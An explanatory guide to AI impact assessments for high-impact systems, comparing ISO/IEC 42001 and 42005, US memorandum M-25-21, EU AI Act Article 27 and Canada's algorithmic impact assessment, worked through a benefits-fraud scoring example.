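# AI impact assessments for high-impact systems: contents, sign-off and audit

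## What an AI impact assessment is and which rules require one

An AI impact assessment is a documented study of how an AI system could affect individuals, groups and society. An organisation does one before putting the system to use and repeats it when the system changes. Governments use different names for it (Canada has the "algorithmic impact assessment", the European Union the "fundamental rights impact assessment") and differ on who has to do one. The core is much the same everywhere. The organisation records the likely effects on people, and what it will do about the bad ones, while it can still decide against the system.

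A government agency that pays unemployment benefit might buy a system from a vendor to select claims for fraud checks. The system scores each claim, an investigator looks into the high-scoring ones, and payment waits until the investigator has finished. Some of these claimants will have done nothing wrong, and they may never learn why the system picked them. *AI Act*, the European Commission's web page on that law, gives a similar example: because people often cannot find out why an AI system reached its result, they may struggle to tell whether it treated an applicant for a public benefit unfairly. These effects have to be written down before the agency switches the system on, and somebody has to answer for that document.

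*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025) requires US federal agencies to complete an AI impact assessment before they deploy any "high-impact" system, meaning roughly one whose output is a principal basis for a decision with serious effects on people. Russell Vought, who directs the White House Office of Management and Budget, issued it as memorandum M-25-21. A reviewer inside the agency who took no part in developing the system comments on the assessment, and an individual signs to accept the risk. The vendor may supply information, but the agency remains responsible.

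European law reaches a similar result with two terms. A *provider* is the organisation that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. A *deployer* is the organisation that uses the system in its own work. Here the vendor is the provider and the agency is the deployer, and Article 27 of the EU AI Act makes the deployer responsible for the fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA). An agency that built its own software would be both. ISO documents use the words differently. They list "AI deployers" among AI producers, alongside developers and testers, so a deployer in an ISO text is not necessarily the organisation that uses the system.

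### The definition in ISO/IEC 42001

The formal definition of an AI impact assessment comes from ISO/IEC 42001, which the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission published in December 2023. Clause 3.24 defines it as a "formal, documented process" by which impacts on individuals, groups and societies are "identified, evaluated and addressed" by organisations that develop, provide or use AI products or services. The Bureau of Indian Standards published an identical national edition, *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System*, in 2024.

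Of the three steps, identifying, evaluating and addressing impacts, the last matters most. An agency that lists wrongly delayed payments as a harm, and rates the harm as serious, has identified and evaluated it but not yet addressed it. To do that, the agency might pay claimants while the check runs. The wording is weaker in ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — AI system impact assessment* (2025), the final draft of a companion standard, ISO/IEC 42005, where the organisation has only to ensure that impacts are "considered". An agency could do that by writing a good file, without changing the system.

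Clause 6.1.4 of ISO/IEC 42001 requires the organisation to work out the consequences of deploying the system, using it as intended and misusing it in foreseeable ways. In doing so, it must take account of the technical and social setting and the jurisdictions involved. The draft of ISO/IEC 42005 ties foreseeable misuse to the readily predictable behaviour of the system's intended users, so misuse need not involve bad intent. In the benefits case, the obvious example is an overworked investigator who starts to treat a high score as proof of fraud.

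An AI impact assessment is one part of an *AI management system*, the set of policies, roles, processes and records by which an organisation governs its AI. ISO/IEC 42001 is a specification for such a system. The system uses *controls*, which are measures that maintain or modify risk, such as a compulsory review or a record that staff must keep. The drafters note that controls may not always have their intended or assumed effect, a caution that applies to any control that consists of paperwork. Dhiman (2026), in *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*, counts thirty-eight reference controls in the standard's annex, under nine objectives. Four of them concern impact assessment, covering the assessment process, the retention of results for a defined period, effects on individuals or groups, and effects on society.

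Clause 6.1.4 requires the organisation to define a process and carry out assessments, but largely lets it decide which systems need a full one. The clause does not limit the requirement to systems with high potential impact, although Dhiman describes it that way.

### How it differs from other assessments

An AI impact assessment is most similar to an AI risk assessment, which ISO/IEC 42001 covers in clause 6.1.2. A risk assessment considers consequences for the organisation as well as for everyone else. For the benefits agency, it would include the cost of a failed project or a lost court case alongside the harm to claimants, whereas an impact assessment would leave out the consequences for the agency itself.

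Under clause 6.1.4, the organisation must consider the results of the impact assessment in its risk assessment. According to a note to clause 6.1.2, those results are useful when the organisation assesses the potential consequences of each risk. For example, if the impact assessment finds that a wrongly flagged claimant could go five weeks without money and miss the rent, the agency lists that as a consequence in the risk assessment. It then judges how likely the consequence is, works out a level of risk, compares that level with its risk criteria and decides which risks to treat first. It treats a risk by choosing controls. Designated managers then have to approve the treatment plan and accept the *residual risk*, which is the risk that remains after the planned controls are in place.

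The link between the two is fairly loose. The word "consider" does not require much of an organisation, and the organisation sets its own criteria for which risks are acceptable. An agency could record a severe harm to claimants, rank it below a modest budget overrun, and still show that it had completed the procedure.

Another reason to keep the documents separate is that the Bureau of Indian Standards' text defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty", and some impacts are almost certain. For example, if every flagged claim must wait for an investigator, every honest person whose claim is flagged will be delayed. An analyst looking for things that might go wrong could easily miss a harm that happens when everything works as designed.

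A data protection impact assessment (DPIA) is narrower. EU and UK law requires one when an organisation's handling of personal data is likely to put people's rights at high risk. The fraud software would probably need one in Europe, and much of the DPIA would overlap with the FRIA. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act, lets a deployer cross-refer to the relevant sections of its DPIA or copy them into the FRIA. The deployer still has to cover whatever the DPIA left out.

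The provider is responsible for the conformity assessment, which checks that a high-risk system meets the AI Act's requirements on matters such as data quality, documentation and human oversight. Among the stand-alone uses listed in Annex III of the Act, outside bodies currently take part only in assessments of biometric systems, so the vendor of the fraud system would check its own product. A system can pass and still do damage if an agency uses it carelessly, so the Act has a separate assessment of the use.

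A model evaluation measures how software performs on tests, such as how often it flags an honest claim. An impact assessment uses that result as evidence, but also has to work out how a wrong flag affects the person flagged. In M-25-21, Vought lists pre-deployment testing and impact assessment as separate practices. An agency that cannot see the vendor's code or data still has to test, for instance by sending queries to the service and observing the responses.

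### Where the practice comes from

Impact assessments are older than AI. The US National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 required federal agencies to write a detailed statement of environmental effects before any major action that would significantly affect the environment. Courts have read this as a procedural duty, so an agency may go ahead with a harmful action if it has properly examined the harm.

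In 2018 Dillon Reisman and colleagues at the AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, applied the idea to software in a report called *Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, drawing on environmental, privacy and human rights assessments. They proposed that public agencies tell the public about a planned system, give outside researchers a way to examine it, and take comments before going ahead. Canada's federal government adopted the name a year later in its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, under which departments fill in a questionnaire about a system before they use it to make or support administrative decisions. Departments mostly assess their own systems, and they publish the results.

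On paper, M-25-21 goes further than the environmental model, because it requires an agency to stop using a high-impact system if it cannot properly mitigate the system's risks.

### The instruments in December 2026

Two of the main texts are voluntary standards. The rest are binding, but they usually apply to different groups. California's privacy regulator has added rules requiring private businesses to assess the risks of certain uses of personal data, including some automated decisions about consumers.

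| Instrument | Who is bound | Legal force | Date of application |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Organisations that choose to adopt it | Voluntary standard; accredited bodies can certify an organisation against it | Available since December 2023 |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | Nobody | Guidance on how to carry out and document an assessment | Available since May 2025 |
| M-25-21 | US federal executive agencies, including independent regulators; the intelligence agencies and national security systems fall outside its risk practices | Binding instruction within the executive branch | Issued 3 April 2025; agencies had 365 days to document the required practices |
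| EU AI Act, Article 27 | Certain deployers of high-risk systems: public bodies, private suppliers of public services, and firms that score credit or price life and health insurance | Binding law | 2 December 2027, with a later date for some existing systems |
| Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making | Federal departments | Binding government policy | In effect since 1 April 2019; compliance due from 1 April 2020 |
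| California's risk assessment regulations | Businesses under the state's consumer privacy law whose use of personal data poses a significant privacy risk | Binding regulation | 1 January 2026; assessments of earlier, continuing activities due by 31 December 2027 |

ISO/IEC 42001 uses "shall" throughout its requirements, so an auditor can find that an organisation has failed to meet one. Certificates typically last three years, with an audit every year, as Dhiman notes. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (2025), the published version of ISO/IEC 42005, offers guidance to organisations of any size and includes a sample template. Because it is guidance, an organisation cannot breach it. A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation manages its AI, but does not show that the fraud software is fair or that the agency has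 met its duties under the AI Act.

M-25-21 replaced a Biden-era memorandum, M-24-10, and kept the impact assessment despite its emphasis on cutting bureaucracy. Agencies had to document the minimum practices for their high-impact systems by 3 April 2026, and an agency whose system falls short must safely discontinue the AI function. But the memorandum creates no rights for the public, so a claimant who lost five weeks of benefit could not rely on it alone to sue the agency for skipping its assessment.

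The European duty does not yet apply. High-risk rules for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the amendment moved them to 2 December 2027, largely because the technical standards were not ready. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline maintained by the European Parliament's research service. By October 2026 the bodies had published one of the standards, on quality management, and were still working on the others.

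The questionnaire for the fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) is also still a draft, which the European Commission published on 16 November 2026 with a request for comments by 15 January 2027. Once the final version is out, deployers will have to use it and notify the national market surveillance authority of the results, according to the Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*.

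If a high-risk system is already in service when the rules begin, they apply to it only after a significant change in its design. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. On a plain reading, a European benefits agency that starts using its fraud software in November 2027 and does not change the design could run it for more than two and a half years before it has to carry out a FRIA, although data protection law would still apply in the meantime.

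American rules leave different gaps. States run unemployment insurance in the United States, but neither M-25-21 nor California's regulations bind a state benefits office, because the memorandum covers federal agencies and the regulations cover private businesses. Older lists of such laws usually include Colorado's AI Act, but Dhiman reports that the state repealed and replaced it in 2026. South Korea's AI Basic Act, effective 22 January 2026, also has a category of high-impact AI, but it calls on operators only to make an effort to assess the effects on people's fundamental rights.

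## Deciding which systems need an assessment and when to repeat it

An organisation that adopts ISO/IEC 42001 or must comply with one of these laws still has to decide which of its AI systems need a full assessment. In this process, commonly called triage, the organisation lists its systems, tests each one against a threshold, and records why any system does not need a full assessment.

### Listing the systems

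AI is often built into other software, so a list of the products an organisation bought as "AI" will miss some of it. US federal agencies compile their yearly inventories under OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting*, which covers embedded and stand-alone AI, whether the agency built or bought it. Agencies list a tool while they are still developing or acquiring it, which leaves time for an assessment before launch. An agency that is unsure whether to report something should include it.

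Each entry describes a use of AI rather than a piece of software. If a benefits agency's staff use one licensed language model to look up the leave policy and to summarise claim files, those are two entries, and only the claim summaries are likely to need much attention. Agencies may report twenty everyday uses collectively, including transcribing meetings, drafting documents and searching internal information, but they must list each high-impact use individually.

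Deciding what to assess is harder when one system feeds another. For example, one tool might read scanned payslips and another might use the figures to score claims for fraud. The payslip reader looks harmless on its own, but a misread figure could raise an honest claimant's score and stop a payment. The final draft of ISO/IEC 42005 lets the organisation decide whether one assessment should cover interconnected systems, and in this example it clearly should.

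The draft also describes a way to apply a threshold with little effort, by filling in a shorter version of the assessment first and completing the full one only if the system turns out to be high-risk. An organisation that assesses only high-risk systems should document what it means by "high-risk". Otherwise each project team will supply its own definition and, because teams usually want to launch, may choose one that excludes its system.

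### A test of effect: M-25-21

Under the US memorandum, a use of AI is high-impact if the output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on certain interests. These include civil rights, privacy, health, safety, and access to critical government services and to things like housing, credit and employment. People will argue mostly about the meaning of "principal basis", which the memorandum does not define, and seldom about whether losing a benefit or a job is significant. The word "a" suggests that a decision can have more than one principal basis.

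To make the test easier to apply, the memorandum lists fifteen categories of use that it presumes to be high-impact. One of them includes detecting fraudulent use of government services, so a federal agency with the benefit-fraud software would start with the label. To remove it, an official has to send the agency's chief AI officer a written determination that the use does not meet the definition. The chief AI officer can overturn the determination at any time, and the agency has to publish a summary of it with the justification. (A waiver is a separate thing: the use stays high-impact, and the agency drops one of the required practices.)

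The presumption applies only to AI "that serves as a principal basis" for a decision, so an agency could argue that its tool never fell under the presumption and that it doesn't have to write a determination. OMB's inventory instructions do little to prevent this, because they have agencies report whether each use is high-impact but include no data field for explaining a "no".

A system can still be high-impact when a human oversees it. The clearest attempt to apply that rule is *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (2026), a memorandum from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the US government's human resources agency. OPM's test is what actually justifies the decision. Suppose AI summarises an applicant's résumé against the job's minimum qualifications. OPM would generally not call the summary a principal basis if an official then reads the whole application,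 checks it against the requirements and gives reasons that cite the applicant's own documents. But if officials simply approve the AI's output, the use is high-impact, whatever the procedure manual requires. OPM applies much the same reasoning to tools that rank candidates, provided an official can trace each score back to the hiring criteria and the applicant's answers.

Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, objects to this in FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). He argues that a tool that assesses candidates and makes recommendations about them will probably strongly influence who gets the job, and that agencies can still choose not to apply the safeguards to it.

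OPM's test is reasonable in principle, but it depends on officials doing most of the work the tool was supposed to save. An official who reads every application in full gains little from a summary, while one with three hundred applications and a deadline will rely on it, and the file may look the same in both cases. Staff cuts make this worse. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) attributes the view in its title to an IT official at the US Department of Agriculture. If an agency decides that a system needs no assessment because staff review its output, that decision ought to lapse when the reviewers leave.

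OPM's model wording for a written determination allows for this. The official describes the workflow, explains why the output is not a principal basis, and commits the agency to revisit the decision if the tool, criteria, workflow or context changes materially, or if tests or audits show that the human review is not working as documented. This is a good pattern for recording a "no" under any of these rules.

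In the fraud case, a high score alone stops the payment before anyone has looked at the claim. The investigator may later decide carefully and independently whether the claimant committed fraud, but that doesn't prevent the delay. A triage form that covers only the final decision would miss this, so the form should cover every step that affects the claimant.

#### Pilots

M-25-21 exempts pilots from its minimum practices, including the impact assessment, if they meet certain conditions. The pilot must be limited in scale and duration, though the memorandum gives no figures for either. The chief AI officer must certify it, and the agency must track the certification centrally. People who may interact with the AI should be able to opt in or out "when possible", and the agency should still apply the minimum practices where practicable.

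A fraud pilot seems unlikely to let claimants opt out, and a claimant wrongly flagged during a pilot could miss the rent just like anyone flagged later. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* instead puts a pilot in scope if its outputs contribute to decisions about real clients, and excludes tests on sample data. This seems the better rule, because it depends on whether anyone can get hurt. An agency can learn a good deal without stopping anyone's payment by running the software on old claims and comparing its flags with what investigators found.

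### A legal list: the EU AI Act

The EU sets its threshold mostly with a list. Annex III of the AI Act names eight areas, such as education, employment, law enforcement and essential services, and describes specific high-risk uses in each. A list is more predictable than a test based on a system's effects, because a vendor can check it before designing a product and two lawyers will usually agree on whether it covers a system.

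They may still disagree about borderline cases. One entry covers systems that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for benefits, or to grant, reduce or revoke them. The fraud software seems to fit, but a vendor might say that it only chooses which claims to check. Article 6(3) also lets a provider treat a listed system as not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it performs a narrow procedural task or only prepares for an assessment that a human will make. This raises much of the same argument as "principal basis" did. But the exception does not cover systems that profile people, and software that scores individual claimants almost certainly does.

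For systems listed in Annex III, Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) only from public bodies, suppliers of public services, and some lenders and insurers. Critical infrastructure systems (point 2 of Annex III) are exempt.

If a public hospital and a supermarket chain buy the same résumé-screening tool, the tool is high-risk in both places, but only the hospital has to write a FRIA, even though applicants could lose out in the same way at either. CECU, a Spanish consumer federation, lists limited scope among its complaints in *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025). *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act*, an article in the European Journal of Law and Technology, argues that Article 27 sets a minimum and that member states can demand stricter scrutiny before deployment, so national governments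 may be able to address the problem, at least for public bodies.

### A score: Canada's questionnaire

Canada starts with a much broader scope. Its directive applies when a system makes or supports an administrative decision at any point, even if it only gives a score or a summary to an officer who makes the final decision. The directive also covers software that is not AI, as long as it replaces or assists human judgment. Covered uses include estimating the probability that a transaction is fraudulent and filtering job applicants by résumé, which a US agency following OPM's advice might well leave out. The directive does not cover checking that an applicant is over eighteen where the regulations set that age.

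Every system in scope goes through a questionnaire, and the score decides how much else the department has to do. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, which produce the *raw impact score*. Another 41 questions about safeguards, worth up to 77 points, produce the *mitigation score*. If the mitigation score is below 80% of its maximum, the raw score stands. At 80% or above, the department deducts 15% from the raw score. What is left, as a percentage of the maximum, gives the level:

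- Level I (little to no impact): 0% to 25%
- Level II (moderate): 26% to 50%
- Level III (high): 51% to 75%
- Level IV (very high): 76% to 100%

Suppose a system has a raw score of 98 out of 169, or 58%. The deduction requires 80% of 77 points, which is 61.6, so the department needs 62 if scores come in whole points.

| | Mitigation score of 61 | Mitigation score of 62 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the maximum | 79.2% | 80.5% |
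| Deduction from the raw score | None | 14.7 points |
| Current score | 98 points (58.0%) | 83.3 points (49.3%) |
| Level | III | II |

(If "15%" meant fifteen percentage points, the system would score 43% and still be in Level II.) One more point for safeguards moves the system from high impact to moderate, even if its effect on the people it makes decisions about is the same.

This encourages departments to work backwards from the level they want. They answer the questions themselves, and the level determines requirements such as the type of peer review, how far humans must be involved, and who approves the system. A team with 61 points has a strong reason to look for one more "yes". It need not have consulted anyone, because consultation is worth only 10 of the 77 points. A department that reports enough safeguards on the form can therefore be required to have fewer safeguards under the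 directive.

The treatment of unknowns has a similar flaw. Departments that do not know the answer to a question are told to choose the option with the lowest score. This is suitably strict for safeguards, because a department gets no credit for a safeguard it does not know about. But when the question is about a risk, a department that has not looked into a danger gets a lower impact score than one that has looked and found it.

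The deduction can lower a system by only one level, and it moves a Level III system into Level II only if the raw score is below about 59%. Departments must be ready to produce evidence for their answers, and they must repeat the questionnaire before the system goes live and publish the result. Some credit for safeguards that work is also fair, since a good appeals process reduces the harm of a wrong decision. But readers should look first at the raw score, which is included in the published results. In the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a machine-learning tool that helps manage employment insurance workload, the department reported a raw score of 30, a mitigation score of 29 and a current score of 30, using an earlier version of the questionnaire. That put the tool in Level I, with no peer review and no notice to clients.

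A bigger weakness is probably that the questionnaire adds together scores for very different things. Questions about data carry up to 55 points and questions about impact up to 52, while the type of decision carries 8. A system with the worst possible answers on both impact and decision, and no points for anything else, would score 60 out of 169, or about 36%, which is Level II. No real system would have this profile, but the example shows how easily low scores elsewhere can hide a severe effect on people.

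### When to repeat an assessment

An assessment describes a system at one moment, and all of these instruments call for organisations to review it later. They differ on what should prompt a review and on whether the review must come before the change that prompts it.

| Instrument | What prompts a new or updated assessment | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001, clause 8.4 | A planned interval, or a proposal for a significant change | When someone proposes the change |
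| ISO/IEC 42005, clause 5.4.2 (final draft) | Changes in intended use or users, customer expectations, data, type or complexity of system, performance, operating environment, law, contracts, internal policies, interested parties, or locations and sectors | Before making the change |
| M-25-21 | A schedule that the agency sets, or a significant modification | The agency sets the procedure in the assessment |
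| EU AI Act, Article 27 | The deployer considers that something in its assessment has changed or is out of date | During use |
| Canada's directive | A schedule, or a change in functionality or scope | A full repeat before launch, then regular reviews |

None of them sets a fixed interval between reviews. The Canadian advice is to review more often when a system handles high volumes, affects many people, works in a fast-changing environment or sits at Level III or IV. Regular reviews matter because a system can go wrong even when nobody has changed it. In a recession, for example, many people may claim unemployment benefit for the first time, and fraud software trained on data from earlier claimants may assess them inaccurately.

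#### A supplier's silent update

In the Bureau of Indian Standards' text of ISO/IEC 42001, clause 8.4 requires an impact assessment when significant changes "are proposed to occur". If the vendor of the fraud software replaced the underlying model without telling anyone, nobody at the agency would have proposed a change, so the clause, read literally, would not apply until the next planned review. Clause 8.2, on risk assessment, also covers changes that have not been proposed, because it refers to changes that "are proposed or occur". The difference may be a drafting accident, but an agency that followed both clauses literally would redo its risk assessment using an impact assessment of the old model. Clause 8.1 helps somewhat, since it requires the organisation to control products from outside suppliers and to review the consequences of unintended changes.

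The agency also has to find out about the update. It can require the vendor, in the contract, to give notice of updates, and ask for the right to stay on the old version while it tests the new one. It can also run a fixed set of old claims with known outcomes through the software every month. If the software used to flag 40 of the 1,000 honest claims in the set and now flags 70, something has changed, and the agency should reopen the assessment even if the vendor has not reported an update.

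M-25-21 handles this case fairly well. It requires monitoring that can detect changes to a system after deployment, and it treats a modification as significant if it alters the AI's impact enough to make earlier evaluations, training or documentation misleading, regardless of the update's size. Canada's scope guide similarly counts an upgrade to a system's analytical capabilities, but not a security patch or a retraining that has no significant effect on how the system works. The EU duty is weaker. As the European Commission describes it, the deployer updates its answers if it "considers" that something has changed, and an agency that never tests the software will have no reason to think so.

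#### An assistant that gains authority to act

An AI assistant's job may change while its model stays the same. For example, the benefits agency might start with an assistant that summarises claim files for staff. A year later, it might let the assistant write to claimants for missing documents and suspend the claims of those who do not reply within ten days. Staff who watch only for new software versions would miss this change.

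This is a change in intended use, the first item on the ISO/IEC 42005 list. Under the American scheme, the change is a significant modification, and the assistant is now presumed high-impact because it affects people's continued eligibility for benefits. If the agency had reported the assistant collectively with its other everyday tools, it would now need to give the assistant a separate entry. A Canadian department would already have assessed the assistant, because it showed summaries to officers making decisions, and would now have to redo the questionnaire.

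In Europe, the assistant may not have been high-risk originally, so the agency would be writing its first FRIA. The agency could also have become a provider. Under Article 25 of the AI Act, an organisation that changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties, which are much heavier than a deployer's.

The simplest safeguard is to check the assessment whenever a system is given new permissions. Someone in the agency has to give the assistant access to the payment system before it can suspend anything, and that person should first have to check whether the assessment covers the new power.

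### Setting the threshold too low or too high

US agencies have been accused of applying the high-impact standard both too broadly and too narrowly. In the post that accompanied its hiring memorandum, OPM complained that agencies were "overly cautious" in reading the standard, which kept them from using AI more widely. Anex-Ries worries that influential tools escape it. Both could easily be right about different agencies. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reports that the Small Business Administration's inspector general wants the agency to classify its high-impact uses better.

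If the threshold is too low, reviewers run out of time. Suppose an agency has 300 uses of AI and one reviewer who can properly check 40 assessments a year. A threshold that covers half the uses would give that reviewer nearly four years of work. The reviewer would start to skim, and would spend no more time on the fraud software than on a tool that sorts the post. Grouping assessments helps a little, and M-25-21 encourages agencies to streamline approvals for closely related uses with similar risks.

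Errors are harder to notice when the threshold is too high than when it is too low. A team that has to assess a harmless tool complains, and somebody reviews the rule. But if a harmful tool falls below the threshold, there may be no assessment for anyone to question, and the people affected may not know the tool exists. The team that describes the tool also usually prefers to avoid an assessment, and it can often do so by writing that the AI "supports" a decision instead of making it.

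An organisation should probably err towards a low threshold for requiring an assessment, and keep the first form short. Canada does roughly this. It includes almost any system that plays a part in a decision, but asks relatively little of Level I systems. Each year, somebody outside the project teams should also recheck a sample of the systems judged not to need an assessment, starting with those where the judgement relied on human review. The useful evidence is how long officials spend on each case and how often they disagree with the AI. If investigators accept 99 of every 100 flags after forty seconds each, the system should have been assessed.

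## What the assessment document must contain

The four main texts differ on what a full assessment must contain. An agency that followed only M-25-21 could leave out foreseeable misuse, and one that followed only Article 27 of the AI Act could leave out the training data. The table compares the texts on thirteen fields that a good assessment needs, plus two less common ones (costs and effects on society). "Elsewhere" means that the text covers the field outside its list of contents.

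| Field | ISO/IEC 42001, B.5.3 to B.5.5 | ISO/IEC 42005, clause 6 | M-25-21, section 4(b)(ii) | AI Act, Article 27(1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose and expected benefit | Positive impacts | 6.3.3, 6.8.2 | A | (a), purpose only |
| Intended use and foreseeable misuse | Both | 6.3.4, 6.3.5, 6.8.3 | A, intended purpose only | (a) and (b), intended use only |
| Data and its fitness | Elsewhere (B.4.3, B.7) | 6.4 | B | No |
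| Model and known limits | Complexity only | 6.5 | B | Indirectly, through the provider's information in (d) |
| Deployment setting | Elsewhere (clause 6.1.4) | 6.6 | No | (a) to (c) |
| People affected | Yes | 6.7 | Partly, in B and C | (c) |
| Benefits and harms | Yes | 6.8.2 | A and C | (d), harms only |
| Failures | Yes | 6.8.3 | Elsewhere (testing, 4(b)(i)) | No separate item |
| Human oversight | Yes | No separate heading | Elsewhere (4(b)(v)) | (e) |
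| Safeguards | Yes, for failures | 6.9 | C | (f) |
| Complaints and remedies | Elsewhere (B.8.3) | No separate heading | Elsewhere (4(b)(vi)) | (f) |
| Reassessment dates | Elsewhere (clause 8.4) | Elsewhere (5.12) | D | Elsewhere (27(2)), without a date |
| Review comments and approval | Elsewhere (B.6.1.3), approval only | Elsewhere (5.11) | F and G | No |
| Costs and savings | No | No | E | No |
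| Effects on society and the environment | B.5.5 | 6.8 | No | No |

In the Bureau of Indian Standards' text of ISO/IEC 42001, B.5.3 lists items that an organisation "should consider documenting". This wording gives organisations much more freedom than the American and European lists do.

Some of the gaps exist because each text puts related requirements outside the assessment. M-25-21 makes human oversight and appeals separate practices. An agency must provide both but doesn't have to describe them in the impact assessment, so the person who signs it may never see the arrangements. Article 27 mostly covers what a deployer knows about its own office and the people it deals with, because other articles make the provider responsible for the quality of the data and the model.

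### Costs, society and the environment

Only M-25-21 requires a cost analysis, which summarizes direct costs and any expected savings. The ISO/IEC 42001 guidance mentions "financial consequences", but as an area of impact on individuals, such as a claimant being unable to pay the rent.

Cost figures help the signatory see what the agency gains in exchange for the harm, but they can mislead. For the fraud software, the agency would count the licence fee, the investigators' time and the money it no longer pays to fraudsters, but not honest claimants' overdraft charges, because it doesn't pay those. The author should put an estimate of the claimants' losses next to the savings. The author should also include the cost of the safeguards. If prompt checks require four more investigators, their salaries are part of the cost of the system.

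ISO is the main source on effects on society. Its guidance in B.5.5 covers environmental sustainability, the economy, government, public health, and culture and values, and it includes good effects as well as bad ones. The fraud software, for example, might discourage people from claiming once they hear that honest claimants have waited weeks for money. Counting wrong flags would not reveal this harm, because people who never apply are never scored. A sentence on the environment is often enough. A small scoring model uses little electricity, and the author can say so with a rough figure. A large language model that reads every page of every claim warrants a proper estimate.

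### Purpose, benefit and intended use

M-25-21 requires the agency to support the expected benefit with specific metrics or qualitative analysis, and to compare it with the existing process. For example, it might be enough to report that the agency now checks claims at random and finds fraud in 3 of every 100, while in a trial on last year's claims, 12 of every 100 that the software selected were fraudulent. "The system will modernise fraud detection and improve efficiency" wouldn't meet the requirement, because nobody could show it to be false.

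That answer also helps to assess the harms, because it means that 88 of every 100 people the software picked were honest. To be fair to the system, the assessment should compare this with random selection, under which 97 of every 100 people who had to wait were honest, since M-25-21 asks about the impacts of using *or not using* AI. But the total number of honest people waiting may still rise if the software selects far more claims than the agency used to check.

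The description of intended use should be specific enough for an outsider to decide whether a particular use is covered. "Supports staff in processing claims" is too vague because it would cover almost any use. A better description might read, "The software scores new unemployment claims on the day they arrive. Investigators use the score to decide which claims to open first. Nobody may treat the score as evidence of fraud or pass it to another department."

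Article 27 adds the period and frequency of use, which matter because repeated scoring can raise a person's chance of being wrongly flagged. Suppose the software wrongly flags 4% of honest claims each time it runs. If it scored every claim weekly for 26 weeks and the errors were independent, an honest claimant's chance of at least one wrong flag would be 1 − 0.96²⁶, or about 65%. The real figure would be lower, because the same details would tend to trigger the same error every week, but it could easily be several times 4%.

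For each foreseeable misuse, the author should name the behaviour, explain why it is likely and describe what will stop it. For example, a manager might rank investigators by how many flags they confirm, which would push them to confirm weak ones. The agency could ban that ranking and have a second person recheck some of the confirmed cases. A sentence such as "Staff will receive training on appropriate use" is not enough, because it doesn't identify a misuse. The table of contents of ISO/IEC 42005 has separate headings for unintended uses and foreseeable misuse. The distinction is useful because another department might ask in good faith for the scores to decide who gets housing support, which would be an unintended use rather than misuse.

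### Data, model and setting

M-25-21 requires a summary of the data used to design, develop, train, test and operate the system, and of how well that data fits the system's purpose. The agency must also describe how it or the vendor collected and prepared the data, what the data includes about groups protected by discrimination law, and whether it will publish the data. ISO/IEC 42001 adds details such as where the data came from, when it was last updated, how it was labelled and what biases it may have.

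In the fraud case, labelling is probably the most important of these. The software learned from old claims that staff had marked as fraudulent or honest, but they could mark a claim as fraudulent only if somebody had investigated it. If investigators used to concentrate on seasonal workers, the records will show more fraud among seasonal workers even if other people cheat just as often. A sufficient answer explains who created the labels and which cases they miss. An answer like "the vendor validated the data and confirmed its quality" is insufficient because it only repeats the vendor's assurance.

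The model field should state the model's type and version, the information it uses, its error rates, and the conditions in which it performs poorly. ISO/IEC 42005 distinguishes between algorithms and models. Roughly, an algorithm is a procedure, and a model is the result of applying a learning algorithm to data. An agency might write that version 4.2 flags 40 of every 1,000 honest claims overall but 90 of every 1,000 honest claims from people with several employers, and that it can't process income from self-employment, so staff handle those claims without a score.

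A figure like "95% accurate" is nearly useless on its own. If 1 claim in 100 is fraudulent, software that never flags anything is 99% accurate. The reader needs separate figures for how many honest people the software flags and how many frauds it misses.

ISO/IEC 42005 has headings for the deployment setting's geographical area, languages, and complexity and constraints. Article 27 starts from the deployer's own process, which is a good way to write this field. For software that scores claims, the author follows one claim through the office: the software scores it on arrival, a high score stops the payment, the claim joins a queue, an investigator opens it, and the claimant gets a letter. Many authors will want to paste in the vendor's product description, but that covers only the software and not how the office handles the claim.

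### The people affected and what could happen to them

Article 27 requires the categories of people and groups likely to be affected in the specific context. ISO/IEC 42005 separates those directly affected from other interested parties. In the fraud case the claimants come first, but their children and other dependants also live on the money, and investigators may find their jobs changed. (B.5.3 of ISO/IEC 42001 lists employment and staff skilling among the matters to document.)

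The assessment should name specific groups, because "claimants, including vulnerable groups" doesn't identify anyone. B.5.4 lists children, elderly people, people with impairments and workers as groups with specific protection needs. The author should also connect each group to a feature of the system. For example, people with irregular pay may be wrongly flagged more often, someone with a serious illness may take longer to send in documents, and a claimant with no savings may face eviction after a delay that another person would barely notice.

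Staff are unlikely to think of all this themselves, so the field should record whom they asked. M-25-21 requires an option for end users and the public to give feedback "where appropriate", and ISO/IEC 42001 suggests consulting researchers, subject experts and users. Some assessment models help more than others with consultation. CECU (2025) credits the Council of Europe's HUDERIA method with involving stakeholders, though its tools for this are still in development. The Catalan data protection authority's model has no specific guidance on public participation. CECU also thinks the Dutch model, FRAIA, encourages real reflection but needs a facilitator to keep the exercise from becoming superficial.

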